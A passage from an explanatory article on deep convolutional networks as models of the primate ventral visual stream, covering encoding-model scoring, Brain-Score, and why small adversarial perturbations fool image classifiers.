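# Deep networks as models of the primate visual stream, and their sensitivity to perturbations people do not notice

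## What are the ventral stream, a convolutional network and an adversarial perturbation?

Convolutional networks are computer programs that learn to name the objects in photographs. Their basic design comes from findings about the visual cortex of cats. The ventral stream is the chain of brain areas that people and other primates use to recognise objects. Since the mid-2010s, neuroscientists have used trained convolutional networks as models of it, because the networks predict the activity of its neurons better than earlier models did. However, someone who knows a network's internal settings can compute a change to a photograph that is too small for a person to notice but makes the network give the wrong name. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation. A network that misnames a photograph that looks unchanged to people may be working differently from the brain, even if it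 predicts the activity of neurons well.

### The ventral stream

About half of a monkey's neocortex deals with vision. Signals from the retina pass through a relay in the thalamus to the primary visual cortex, V1, at the back of the head. From there they travel through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, IT, a route described in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012). Damage near the start of this chain causes blindness in part of the visual field. Damage to IT can leave sight intact but make complex objects hard to tell apart, though the deficit varies and some studies found none. Most of the detailed evidence comes from electrodes in macaque monkeys. People probably have an equivalent of IT in and around the lateral occipital cortex, but anatomists have not settled the match.

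Each visual neuron responds only to light from one region of the scene, its receptive field. Researchers measure its size in degrees of visual angle, and one degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. Near the centre of gaze, a V1 receptive field spans 0.5 to 2 degrees. *Reunification of Object and View-Center Background Information* gives 2 to 10 degrees for V4 and 10 to 30 for IT. When a monkey looks at a photograph of a dog, a V1 neuron may receive light from a few hairs at the edge of an ear, and an IT neuron from the whole animal.

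Some sixty years ago, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found two kinds of neuron in V1 of the cat. A simple cell has a receptive field with separate light and dark zones. It responds strongly to an edge at one angle and in one place, and adding up the light in each zone predicts its response fairly well. *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* explains that a complex cell also responds to edges at one angle, but keeps responding when the light and dark bands shift position within its field. In the wiring scheme Hubel and Wiesel proposed, a simple cell acts roughly like a logical AND, firing when several inputs arranged in a row are active together, and a complex cell acts like an OR, firing when any one of several simple cells with the same preferred angle is active.

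Neurons further along the ventral stream are less well understood. Many V2 neurons respond to illusory contours, edges that people perceive where the image has no change in brightness. V4 neurons are sensitive to colour and to curved shapes. But Kreiman (2018), in *Adventures into terra incognita*, a textbook chapter on these middle areas, writes that there is no unified theory of which features drive their neurons, and suggests that the features may have no short description in English.

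Object identity becomes easy to read out in IT. Few IT neurons detect one particular object. A typical neuron responds strongly to about a tenth of the object images it is shown, and those images have no obvious common feature. The identity lies in the pattern across many neurons. An experimenter can tell one object from others by counting the spikes of a few hundred IT neurons over about 50 milliseconds, multiplying each count by a fixed weight and adding the results. This works even when the object's position and size change moderately, but it works less well on earlier areas. DiCarlo and colleagues call the transformation from retina to IT "untangling", because the retina already carries all the information about the object, but in a form from which no weighted sum can extract it.

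A first wave of activity reaches IT about 100 milliseconds after an image appears, with a lag of about 10 milliseconds from one area to the next. Published latencies for single areas vary. Kreiman tabulates means of 66 milliseconds in V1, 82 in V2 and 104 in V4 from anaesthetised monkeys, which would put V4 no earlier than the usual figure for IT. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* counted spikes in awake macaques starting at 40 milliseconds in V1 and 70 in V4, to match the typical latencies observed there. Anaesthesia may explain part of the difference. Latencies also vary widely within each area, so the fastest V2 neurons can fire before the slowest V1 neurons.

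The order in which the areas respond is better established than the exact times. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Expanded Triple-N Dataset Reveals Hierarchical Dynamics and Cross-Species Correspondence*, recorded 8,794 units in V1, V2 and V4 while two macaques viewed 1,000 natural photographs. Combined with earlier IT recordings, the data show that responses start later at each stage from V1 to IT. Brain imaging in people suggests the same order. *Characterizing Spatiotemporal Population Receptive Fields in Human Visual Cortex with fMRI* estimates that responses peak at about 50 to 110 milliseconds in V1 and 70 to 170 in V4.

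Monkeys can report what they saw within about 250 milliseconds and people within about 350, and much of that time goes to producing the response movement. This leaves little time for signals to travel up to IT, back down and up again. DiCarlo and colleagues therefore adopt the working hypothesis that rapid recognition is largely a one-way cascade, though they accept that searching a cluttered scene needs feedback.

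### How a convolutional network works

A standard convolutional network is also a one-way cascade. VGG-16 is a simple example. *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance* (Lindsay and Miller, 2018) used it as a stand-in for the ventral stream. Its input is a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network receives 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. On the scale used below, each number runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright).

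The first operation is filtering. A filter in the first layer of VGG-16 is a grid of 27 weights, 3 pixels wide, 3 pixels high and three colours deep. The program lays the grid over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, and adds up the products along with a constant. The sum is large where the patch resembles the pattern in the filter, for example a dark-to-light edge at 45 degrees. Sliding the filter across the image gives a feature map, a grid of these sums that shows how well the pattern fits at each place. This sliding sum is the "convolution" in the name. The first layer has 64 filters and so produces 64 maps.

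The next step, rectification, replaces every negative number with zero. A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so without a non-linear step like this, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer.

Pooling then shrinks the maps. VGG-16 divides each map into 2-by-2 blocks and keeps only the largest number in each block, which halves the map's width and height. The pooled value doesn't depend on where in the block the pattern was.

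VGG-16 has 13 layers of filters, with five rounds of pooling among them. From the second layer on, the filters operate on the feature maps below, so their units (the individual entries in a map) respond to combinations of patterns. The units' receptive fields also grow, from a patch of the image 3 pixels wide in the first layer to one 196 pixels wide, most of the image, in the thirteenth.

The last stage is a classifier. Three layers without the sliding-filter structure turn the final maps into 1,000 scores, one for each category of object. The network converts the scores s into probabilities with the softmax formula,

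p(c | x) = exp(s_c) / Σ_k exp(s_k),

and its answer is the category with the highest probability. Since the very last layer is a weighted sum of the activity below it, it resembles the way experimenters read object identity out of IT.

The weights start as random numbers, and a training program adjusts them using ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs that people have labelled. For a photograph x with correct label y, the program computes a loss, usually L(θ, x, y) = −log p(y | x), where θ stands for all the weights. The loss is near zero when the network gives y a probability near 1, and it grows as that probability falls. Backpropagation computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change with a tiny change in each weight. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the program repeats this over the whole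 collection many times. Training sets no targets for the inner layers, but Celeghin, Borriero and colleagues (2023) note in *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* that first-layer filters commonly become detectors of oriented edges, as in V1.

### Where the design follows the cortex and where it departs from it

Filtering followed by pooling is close to an arithmetic version of Hubel and Wiesel's scheme, with the rectified filter corresponding to the simple cell and the pooling step to the complex cell. The engineer Kunihiko Fukushima stacked such pairs into a network in 1980, explicitly as a model of the brain, and modern convolutional networks derive from that design. As in the early visual areas, neighbouring units in these networks respond to neighbouring parts of the scene.

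Other parts of the design come from engineering. A convolutional network applies the same set of weights at every position. The result is similar to V1, which has neurons for each edge angle all over the visual field, as Lindsay and Miller point out. But a neuron has no obvious way of copying its connection strengths to another neuron centimetres away. Training differs more, because an infant does not receive a million labelled photographs. DiCarlo and colleagues suggest that the ventral stream learns mostly without labels, by using the fact that images close together in time usually show the same object.

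Visual areas in the brain also receive extensive feedback from higher areas, which a network like VGG-16 lacks. The same image never evokes exactly the same spikes twice, whereas a trained network normally gives the same output for the same input. The eye has its best resolution at the centre of gaze, while the network's input is equally sharp everywhere. Celeghin and colleagues add that several routes from the retina bypass V1. These routes are substantial, since later visual areas keep between 20% and 80% of their normal activity after damage to V1, depending on the study. It is not obvious in advance which of these differences, if any, are related to adversarial perturbations.

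### The discovery of adversarial perturbations

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (December 2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make a network output a chosen wrong label, while keeping all pixel values within their legal range. The exact minimum is too hard to compute for a deep network, so they approximated it with a numerical search guided by the network's gradients.

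The search worked easily on AlexNet, the convolutional network that had won the ImageNet competition in 2012. The original photographs showed various objects, but AlexNet classified every altered version displayed in the paper as an ostrich. To a person, the altered photographs looked the same as the originals. The average distortion was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale (a root mean square over all pixel values), which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

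Szegedy and colleagues compared random noise with computed changes on images of handwritten digits. Random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while far smaller computed changes made the network misclassify them every time. So the direction of the change matters much more than its size. The images with computed changes often fooled other networks too, including ones with a different architecture or different training images.

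### Definitions and sizes

Write f(x) for the class to which a network assigns the image x. An adversarial perturbation of size at most ε is a change δ, one number for each pixel value, such that

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring how large a change is. Two norms are common. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, max |δᵢ|. The L2 norm is the overall length of the change, √(Σ δᵢ²), as in Pythagoras's theorem with 150,528 dimensions instead of two. A value of ε means little without its norm and the size of the image:

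| Change | L∞ | L2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4/255 at every value of a 224×224 colour image | 0.016 | 6.1 |
| One pixel turned from black to white | 1 | 1.73 |
| A 10×10 black square turned white | 1 | 17.3 |
| 8/255 at every value of a 32×32 colour image | 0.031 | 1.74 |

People usually miss the kind of change in the top row, yet its L2 norm is more than three times that of the white pixel in the next row, which anyone can spot on a black background. Norms are a convenient but sometimes poor proxy for visibility. The definition does not require δ to be invisible to people, and only an experiment with people can show that it is.

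### Attacks, robust accuracy and adversarial training

A white-box attack computes δ with full knowledge of the network, weights included. It uses the same gradients as training does, but with the roles swapped: the weights stay fixed, and the attack changes the image so as to raise the loss. The usual method is projected gradient descent. Starting from the image or a random point near it, the attack nudges every pixel value by a small amount α in whichever direction raises the loss. If the total change now exceeds ε, the attack trims it back to the limit, and it repeats the two steps many times. For the L∞ norm, one round is

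x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)) ),

where Π is the trimming. In a transfer attack, by contrast, the attacker has no access to the target's weights and computes δ on a substitute network, in the hope that it will work on the target as well.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation δ of size at most ε. Nobody can try every δ, so researchers run several strong attacks and count the images the network still classifies correctly. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that this gives an upper bound, because a better attack might still succeed. The paper reports a network that classifies 94.78% of normal test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 photographs in ten categories, but has a robust accuracy of 0% at an L∞ size of 8/255.

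The most widely used defence is adversarial training, which means attacking the network throughout training and teaching it the correct labels for the attacked images. Szegedy and colleagues had already considered the idea, but, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) recounts, their search was too slow to run inside a training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form:

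min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attack, which is the change within the limit that most increases the loss on a given image. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that it lowers the loss on these worst cases, averaged (the E) over images and their labels. In practice, the training program approximates the maximum with a few steps of projected gradient descent on each batch of images, then uses the perturbed batch to update the weights.

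If the inner maximum is small, no permitted perturbation works, but projected gradient descent is not guaranteed to find that maximum. Mądry and colleagues had only experimental grounds for trusting it. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

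Networks that have gone through adversarial training are called robust, and those trained in the ordinary way are called standard. Robust networks resist attacks better than standard ones, but they are still often fooled. The best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy under their strongest white-box attack and 64% under transfer attacks. They also found that robust networks need considerably more capacity than networks that only have to classify normal images. Later work has raised the scores, but Salvatore and colleagues judged in March 2026 that networks are nowhere near as robust as human vision, or at least that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people.

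## Why were networks trained to recognise objects adopted as models of visual cortex?

Before 2014, neuroscientists could predict the responses of V1 neurons fairly well, but they had no comparable model of V4 or IT. A V1 simple cell behaves much like a Gabor filter, a small patch of light and dark stripes that fades towards its edges, and researchers could set the angle and width of the stripes by hand. Celeghin and colleagues write that this approach had limited success further along the ventral stream. Networks optimised to recognise objects predicted V4 and IT much better, although their designers had not tuned them to recordings from either area.

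### Hand-built models of the ventral stream

HMAX is a later relative of the Neocognitron, Fukushima's 1980 network, and many of its settings come from published measurements of the ventral stream. *Neural Tuning Size in a Model of Primate Visual Processing* describes its four stages. The first two correspond to the simple and complex cells of V1. Units in the third stage respond to a larger fragment of the image, such as part of a particular face, at roughly one location, and units in the fourth respond to such a fragment anywhere in the image.

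In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) found that HMAX recognised objects nearly as well as people did when the objects' position, size and orientation were fixed, but fell far behind when these varied. They trained the same kind of simple classifier on the outputs of HMAX and on recordings from monkeys. On the hardest images, HMAX did worse than a sample of 128 V4 sites, even after the researchers had trained it on the test images. It also predicted IT responses no better than a model of V2 did.

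### How researchers score a model against recorded neurons

A network has thousands or millions of units, and nobody knows in advance which unit should correspond to which neuron. Researchers therefore build an encoding model, which is the network plus a fitted mapping from its units to the recorded neurons. They show the same images to a monkey and to the network, and for each image they record the firing rate at every neural site (one electrode, which may pick up one neuron or several) and the activity of the units in one layer. For each site, they use regression to find the weighted sum of unit activities that best matches its firing rates on some of the images. They then test whether the same weights predict the site's responses to the remaining images.

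Here is an invented example with one IT site and a layer of only two units. Suppose the regression on the training images gave the rule

firing rate = 5 + 10 × (unit 1) + 5 × (unit 2).

Four new images then give these results, in spikes per second:

| New image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Predicted rate | Measured rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| Chair | 1 | 3 | 30 | 40 |
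| Face | 3 | 1 | 40 | 30 |

The predicted and measured rates correlate at r = 0.6, so the model accounts for 36% (0.6²) of the variance in the measured rates.

Even a perfect model could not reach 1, because the site's response to the same image varies from one presentation to the next. To estimate how much of the variance is repeatable, researchers split the presentations of each image into two halves and correlate the average responses. Suppose that correlation is 0.67. Each half contains only half the data, so a standard correction (the Spearman–Brown formula) raises the figure to 2 × 0.67 / (1 + 0.67) = 0.8 for the full average, which is called the noise ceiling. The model has predicted 0.36 / 0.8 = 45% of the variance that a perfect model could predict, and this percentage is the site's neural predictivity. The score for a whole brain area is usually the median over its sites.

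Some researchers report a corrected correlation instead of a percentage of variance explained. In the example, that would be 0.6 / √0.8 = 0.67, which looks much better than 45% but describes the same result. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless they follow the same convention.

The regression also has a lot of freedom, since a real layer has thousands of units to combine. A high score means that a weighted sum of the layer's activity can reproduce the neuron's responses, even if no single unit behaves like the neuron.

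### The 2014 experiments

Yamins and colleagues recorded from 168 IT sites and 128 V4 sites in two awake macaques. The monkeys saw 5,760 images, each for 100 milliseconds, and the researchers averaged the spikes that arrived between 70 and 170 milliseconds after each image appeared. The images showed computer models of 64 objects in eight categories: animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables. The objects varied widely in position, size and viewing angle. The researchers pasted each object onto a randomly chosen natural scene, so the background gave no clue to the category.

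They then generated nearly 6,000 small convolutional networks. The networks differed in 57 settings, such as the number of layers (one to three), the type of pooling, and the ranges from which their random filter weights were drawn. For every network, the researchers measured how well a simple classifier could name the object categories from its output, and how well that output predicted responses at the IT sites. Among networks with randomly chosen settings, the two measures correlated at r = 0.55. When a search program chose settings to improve recognition, the correlation rose to 0.78. The most accurate networks from that search predicted IT responses as well as networks that another search had selected for their fit to IT. Recognition accuracy tracked the fit to IT much more closely than any single setting did.

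This suggested that a more accurate network would predict IT even better. The researchers built one by combining several deeper networks, choosing the combination using a separate set of images with different objects and backgrounds. The resulting network, named HMO after the search method (hierarchical modular optimization), had four layers and 1,250 outputs. It recognised the test objects as accurately as a classifier applied to the IT recordings. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance at the typical IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below predicted V4 best, at 51.7%. The best earlier model for V4, the V2 model, predicted 34.1%.

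Yamins and colleagues tested whether HMO predicted IT well merely because IT neurons respond differently to different categories. They made predictions from the correct category labels alone. The labels predicted IT better than chance but clearly worse than HMO, and they predicted essentially nothing in V4. So HMO captured aspects of the neural response beyond category, though it left about half of the explainable variance in both IT and V4 unexplained.

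HMO was built for research, and the obvious next candidates were networks that had recently won computer vision competitions. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (Cadieu, Hong and colleagues, 2014), from the same laboratory, compared HMO with AlexNet and a 2013 network by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, using 1,960 images of the same general kind. A direct comparison would have favoured the networks, because AlexNet supplies 4,096 noiseless numbers per image and the electrodes supplied 168 noisy ones. The researchers therefore used 80 units or 80 sites at a time and added noise to the units to match the recordings. With these adjustments, the Zeiler–Fergus network supported object categorisation as well as the IT sites did, while HMAX stayed near chance.

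AlexNet and the Zeiler–Fergus network also predicted the IT sites better than HMO did, and about as well as the recorded V4 sites did. V4 provides most of IT's input, so this is a respectable result, though the 128 recorded sites are a tiny sample of V4. The two networks' prediction accuracy was highly correlated across IT sites (r = 0.96), while the correlation between the Zeiler–Fergus network and V4 was much lower (r = 0.48). Cadieu and colleagues left open whether the networks used mechanisms similar to the brain's.

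Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, reached a similar conclusion using representational similarity analysis, which needs no regression. For every pair of images, this method measures how different the two response patterns are, first in the brain and then in the model. The score is the correlation between the two resulting tables of differences. They applied the method to responses to 96 pictures of isolated objects, measured with brain scans in people and neuron recordings in monkeys.

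In both species, human and animal faces form one cluster in IT although they look quite different, and inanimate objects form another. None of the 27 models with little or no training on labelled images, including HMAX, reproduced these clusters. AlexNet's best layer came closer, with a correlation with human IT of 0.24, compared with 0.17 for the other 27 models combined and at least 0.26 for a perfect model. Adding detectors for faces, bodies and animate things and reweighting the layers to fit IT raised the correlation to 0.38. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte credited the success to training on labels, but AlexNet also had more layers than HMAX, so the comparison could not separate the effect of labels from that of depth.

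### The argument from task optimisation

These results fit a general argument about why a network built by engineers should resemble a brain. Object identity can be read out of IT, so a perfect model of IT would recognise objects well. But accurate recognition doesn't guarantee a good model of IT, since a list of correct labels is perfectly accurate and yet predicted IT poorly in the 2014 experiment. Yamins and colleagues proposed that networks that recognise objects well will also resemble IT if they have a suitable architecture, such as a convolutional one. Recognising objects despite changes in position, size and background is hard, and there may be few ways to do it within such an architecture. If so, evolution and development in the primate should produce a similar solution to optimisation in a computer.

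The argument changed how neuroscientists built models. Earlier researchers tried to work out what each neuron responds to and then built that into the model. In what Celeghin and colleagues call the goal-driven approach, researchers first optimise a network for a task that matters to the animal, then compare it with neurons. They do not need to describe in words the features V4 neurons respond to. They use the recordings only to fit the final regression weights, so the same network can model any newly recorded site.

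The order of a network's layers matches the order of brain areas better after suitable training, which is evidence for the argument. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared networks with the same architecture trained on different tasks. For most tasks, the layer that best predicted V4 was above the one that best predicted V1. In an untrained network, and in networks trained on some tasks such as detecting edges or solving jigsaws, the same layer best predicted both areas, so the layered design alone does not produce the match.

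The argument can fail if the task is wrong, since primates do much more with vision than sort images into 1,000 categories, or if the task and architecture allow many different solutions. *Non-uniqueness Phenomenon of Object Representation in Modeling IT Cortex* raises the second objection. Finding a network that is accurate and predicts IT fairly well does not answer this objection, because another network might do equally well in a different way.

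### Brain-Score

By 2018 there were dozens of accurate networks and no standard way of comparing them with the brain. *Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) introduced a public benchmark of the same name. A network's overall score was the average of three measures: how well it predicted neural responses in V4, how well it predicted those in IT, and how closely its pattern of mistakes matched that of people.

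The neural data came from 88 V4 sites and 168 IT sites in two macaques that had viewed 2,560 images. To keep the regression manageable, the procedure first compressed each layer's activity to 1,000 numbers per image. For the behavioural data, 1,472 people saw an image for a tenth of a second and chose which of two objects it had shown. A network scored well if the same images were difficult for it and for people, so a network that made no mistakes would not get a perfect score.

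Schrimpf and colleagues confirmed the link between a network's accuracy and its similarity to the brain. Across all the networks, ImageNet accuracy correlated with Brain-Score at r = 0.92, but the correlation was no longer statistically significant among networks that classified at least 70% of ImageNet images correctly. The three networks with the highest Brain-Scores were DenseNet-169 and ResNet-101, which are deep networks from computer vision, and CORnet-S, a much shallower network with recurrent connections, designed for neuroscience. Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues (2019) presented CORnet-S in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*.

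According to MIT Quest's *Brain-Score* page, the platform is now an open-source project developed with EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, and accepts language models as well as vision models. But its overall ranking has become harder to interpret as the number of tests has grown. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) examined 80 models that had results on all 69 measures it considered, and found an average correlation between measures of only 0.198. Behavioural scores accounted for 95% of the variance in the overall score and neural predictivity for 33%. A model near the top of the overall ranking is therefore likely to make mistakes like a person's, but may not be especially good at predicting neural responses.

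Larger networks have widened this gap between behaviour and neurons. EPFL's *New preprint* (2025), which announces a study of scale, reports that scaling models up brings them closer to primate behaviour while their match to neurons levels off. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *scaling brain models*, have since compared more than 600 models on eight datasets to find out which resources still help when increased. These resources include training on brain recordings and the mapping from network to brain, as well as ordinary training.

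### Images designed to drive V4

Brain-Score tests a model's predictions on images that experimenters chose without reference to the model. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo set a harder test in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*. They fitted an encoding model to V4 sites in macaques, then used it to design new images. Their program adjusted the pixels to raise the response that the model predicted for a chosen site, a method similar to a white-box attack but with a different goal.

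When the monkeys viewed these synthetic images, many of the targeted sites fired more strongly than they did for any natural image in the experiment. The researchers also tried to raise the activity of one site while keeping its neighbours quiet, and partly succeeded even where the sites' receptive fields overlapped.

The experiment strengthened the case for the networks considerably, because a model that had only picked up regularities shared by natural photographs would not be expected to succeed on images that look like nothing in nature. However, the images tested only changes that the model predicted would matter to V4. The experiment did not check for changes that have a large effect on the network and little or none on the neurons.

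### Different networks with similar scores

If good prediction of IT depended on the right architecture, networks with different architectures should predict it to different degrees. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, compared nine networks with 8 to 201 layers and 1.2 million to 138 million parameters. The brain data were scans of 24 people looking at 62 pictures. As in the Cambridge study, the researchers compared tables of differences between images. They tested each network before and after training, and with and without reweighting its features to fit the brain data. They scored the fitted models on people and pictures left out of the fitting.

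On average, the networks explained these shares of the explainable variance in human IT:

| | Without fitting to IT | With fitting to IT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random weights | 12% | 21% |
| Trained on ImageNet | 19% | 48% |

Training and fitting helped much more together than either did alone. Storrs and colleagues conclude that recognition training gives a network features that matter to IT, but in the wrong proportions, and that fitting corrects the proportions. After both steps, the nine networks differed from one another no more than individual people did. Neither depth nor ImageNet accuracy predicted which networks fitted better. The networks also explained V1 well once fitting gave more weight to their early layers.

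The nine networks may have scored about equally because the features they share, such as local filters stacked in many layers, are what matters for modelling IT. Alternatively, the test may have been too coarse to tell them apart, since it used only 62 pictures and the scans were noisy. Storrs and colleagues caution that a better model may exist, but more data of the same kind may not be enough to find it. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) scored a broad range of models on scans of people watching short videos, and the models again came out about equal. However, a stricter comparison that used the relations between brain areas revealed failures even in top-ranked models.

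Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), however, found a different pattern in recordings from single electrodes. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, they report that the most accurate networks on ImageNet predicted IT worse than older, less accurate ones did in all three sets of recordings they examined on the Brain-Score website. They then tested 135 networks on recordings from two other monkeys, made with detailed colour photographs, and found the same decline. The trade-off also applied to transformers, a newer architecture without the sliding filters of a convolutional network, and to networks that had learned without labels.

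The new recordings also hinted at the cause. The experimenters showed each photograph many times at different positions relative to the monkey's gaze, so they could map which parts of the photograph excited the neurons. The neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and things that usually accompany faces. In highly accurate networks, the units that fitted these neurons best often responded strongly to the background instead. This suggests that the networks kept improving on ImageNet by using information that IT does not emphasise.

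A change in training partly reversed the decline. Linsley and colleagues trained six networks on ImageNet with an extra penalty whenever the image regions that influenced a network's answer differed from those that people had marked as important. These networks predicted IT significantly better than any of the others. Their architectures were ordinary, which suggests that the training had been a bigger problem than the architecture.

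The new recordings sample IT narrowly, because each monkey saw only 14 photographs and all the electrodes were in parts of IT that respond strongly to faces. The decline also appears in the three Brain-Score datasets, which makes it less likely that the narrow sampling produced the result. Linsley and colleagues found a decline, but other studies found a plateau. In Schrimpf's comparison the correlation faded above 70% accuracy, and the EPFL group saw the neural match level off with scale. None of these studies supports the 2014 expectation that better recognition would keep producing better models of IT.

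### Compact models of single neurons

The networks that predict neurons best are usually so large that it is hard to say what they compute. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) asked whether they need to be that large. They built a large and highly predictive model of macaque V4, then compressed it separately for each neuron through distillation and pruning. In distillation, a small network learns to reproduce the large network's predictions. In pruning, a program removes filters from the small network one at a time, as long as the predictions stay accurate. The original model had 60 million parameters and the compact models have roughly 10,000 each, according to ScienceBlog's *Shrunken AI Models Reveal How the Brain’s Visual Neurons Actually Work*.

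A network of that size is small enough to analyse in detail. The researchers traced how one compact model came to respond to dots, and used this to form a hypothesis about the wiring of dot-selective V4 neurons that physiologists can test. Models of V1 and IT neurons could also be greatly compressed.

This weakens any inference from the success of large networks that a V4 neuron's responses are too complicated for a small model to capture. A compact model predicts one neuron but cannot name any objects, so predicting a neuron does not require a system that performs the neuron's task, even though the 2014 studies had linked the two. Compact models cannot replace large networks, however, because distillation requires a large network to begin with. Nor do they explain why V4 should contain a neuron that responds to dots, which is the kind of fact that the argument from task optimisation was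 meant to explain.

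## Why can a change too small to notice alter a network's answer?

Researchers have not agreed on an explanation. The main candidates concern how a network adds up its inputs, which patterns it learns from photographs, and how much of the space of possible images it assigns to each category. More than one may be right. They have different implications for networks as models of the brain, because neurons also add up many inputs, whereas a network that relied on patterns people don't use would be recognizing images differently from people.

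### Small changes that add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy argued that a deep network is fragile because it behaves too much like a plain weighted sum of its inputs. Researchers had at first suspected that the cause was the network computing a very irregular function of the image.

Take an invented unit that computes a weighted sum of all 150,528 values in a 224×224 colour image, with every weight equal to either +0.01 or −0.01. Now change every value by one brightness step, 1/255. If an attacker raises the values that have positive weights and lowers the others, every change pushes the sum upwards, and the total shift is

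150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

If each value instead goes up or down at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift is

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015.

For comparison, an image of random pixel values would typically give this unit a sum of about 2, positive or negative. The aligned change can therefore outweigh the image, while the random one makes almost no difference. With n inputs, weights of average size m and changes of size ε, the aligned shift is εmn. It grows in proportion to n, while the random shift grows only with √n. This is why Szegedy's computed changes fooled networks that withstood much stronger random noise.

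A deep network combines many sums, and each first-layer filter in VGG-16 takes only 27 input values. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that the whole network still responds to small changes roughly as one weighted sum would, because its parts are nearly linear. Rectification, for example, leaves positive numbers unchanged. Designers favour nearly linear parts because they make networks easier to train.

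If the hypothesis is right, an attack should need only one step. Goodfellow and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss once and moved every pixel value by ε in the direction that raised the loss. On handwritten digits they used ε = 0.25, a visible change that still leaves the digits readable. This made a network with hidden layers misclassify 89.4% of the images and a classifier without them misclassify 99.9%, so the weakness does not depend on depth. Training on images with random noise of the same size hardly helped, because random noise rarely points in a harmful direction. Training on adversarial examples cut the error rate to 17.9%.

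The hypothesis also offers a reason why perturbations transfer from one network to another. Two networks trained on the same task should learn similar weights, so a change aligned with one set is largely aligned with the other. When a deep network and the classifier without hidden layers both misread an attacked digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. Agreement fell to 54.3% when the second system compared images with stored patterns instead of taking weighted sums. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that linearity does not account for all the shared mistakes.

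There is also evidence against the linear explanation. If a network were truly linear around an image, one large step would work as well as many small ones, but attacks that repeat the step, such as projected gradient descent, are stronger. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of linearity directly. A network built from rectified sums is exactly linear within small regions of image space and bends at the borders between them. Along straight lines from an image, the researchers found more of these borders in the direction of the one-step attack than in random directions, and they concluded that the explanation's basic assumption is false. Small changes can still add up in a function that bends, but a single weighted sum is a poor description of what happens between an image and its perturbed version.

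The arithmetic also does not explain why a network's weights favour directions that people ignore. A cortical neuron adds up thousands of inputs too, so summation alone does not set networks apart from brains. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, works out when a linear classifier has adversarial examples, assuming that the correct labels also follow from a weighted sum. Either the image must lie closer to the classifier's decision boundary than to the true one, or the classifier's weights must point in a different direction from the true weights. If the two sets of weights were identical, any change that flipped the classifier's answer would also change the correct answer.

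Tanay and Griffin proposed one answer in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016). Photographs hardly vary in some directions of image space. A decision boundary that tilts along those directions can pass very close to the photographs and still separate the categories correctly.

### Predictive patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks rely on these directions because they are informative. Photographs contain faint patterns that correlate with the category, and training that rewards only accuracy does not favour a tail or an ear over a faint pattern that predicts the label equally well.

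They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to average zero. With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0.

A useful feature is robust if this still holds after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image:

E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

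A feature is useful but non-robust if it helps a network classify normal images but a small perturbation can make it indicate the wrong category.

To find out whether ordinary photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every image looks mislabelled to a person. For example, they might take a photograph of a dog, perturb it slightly so that a standard network answers "cat", and label the result "cat". They then trained a new network from scratch on this set and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

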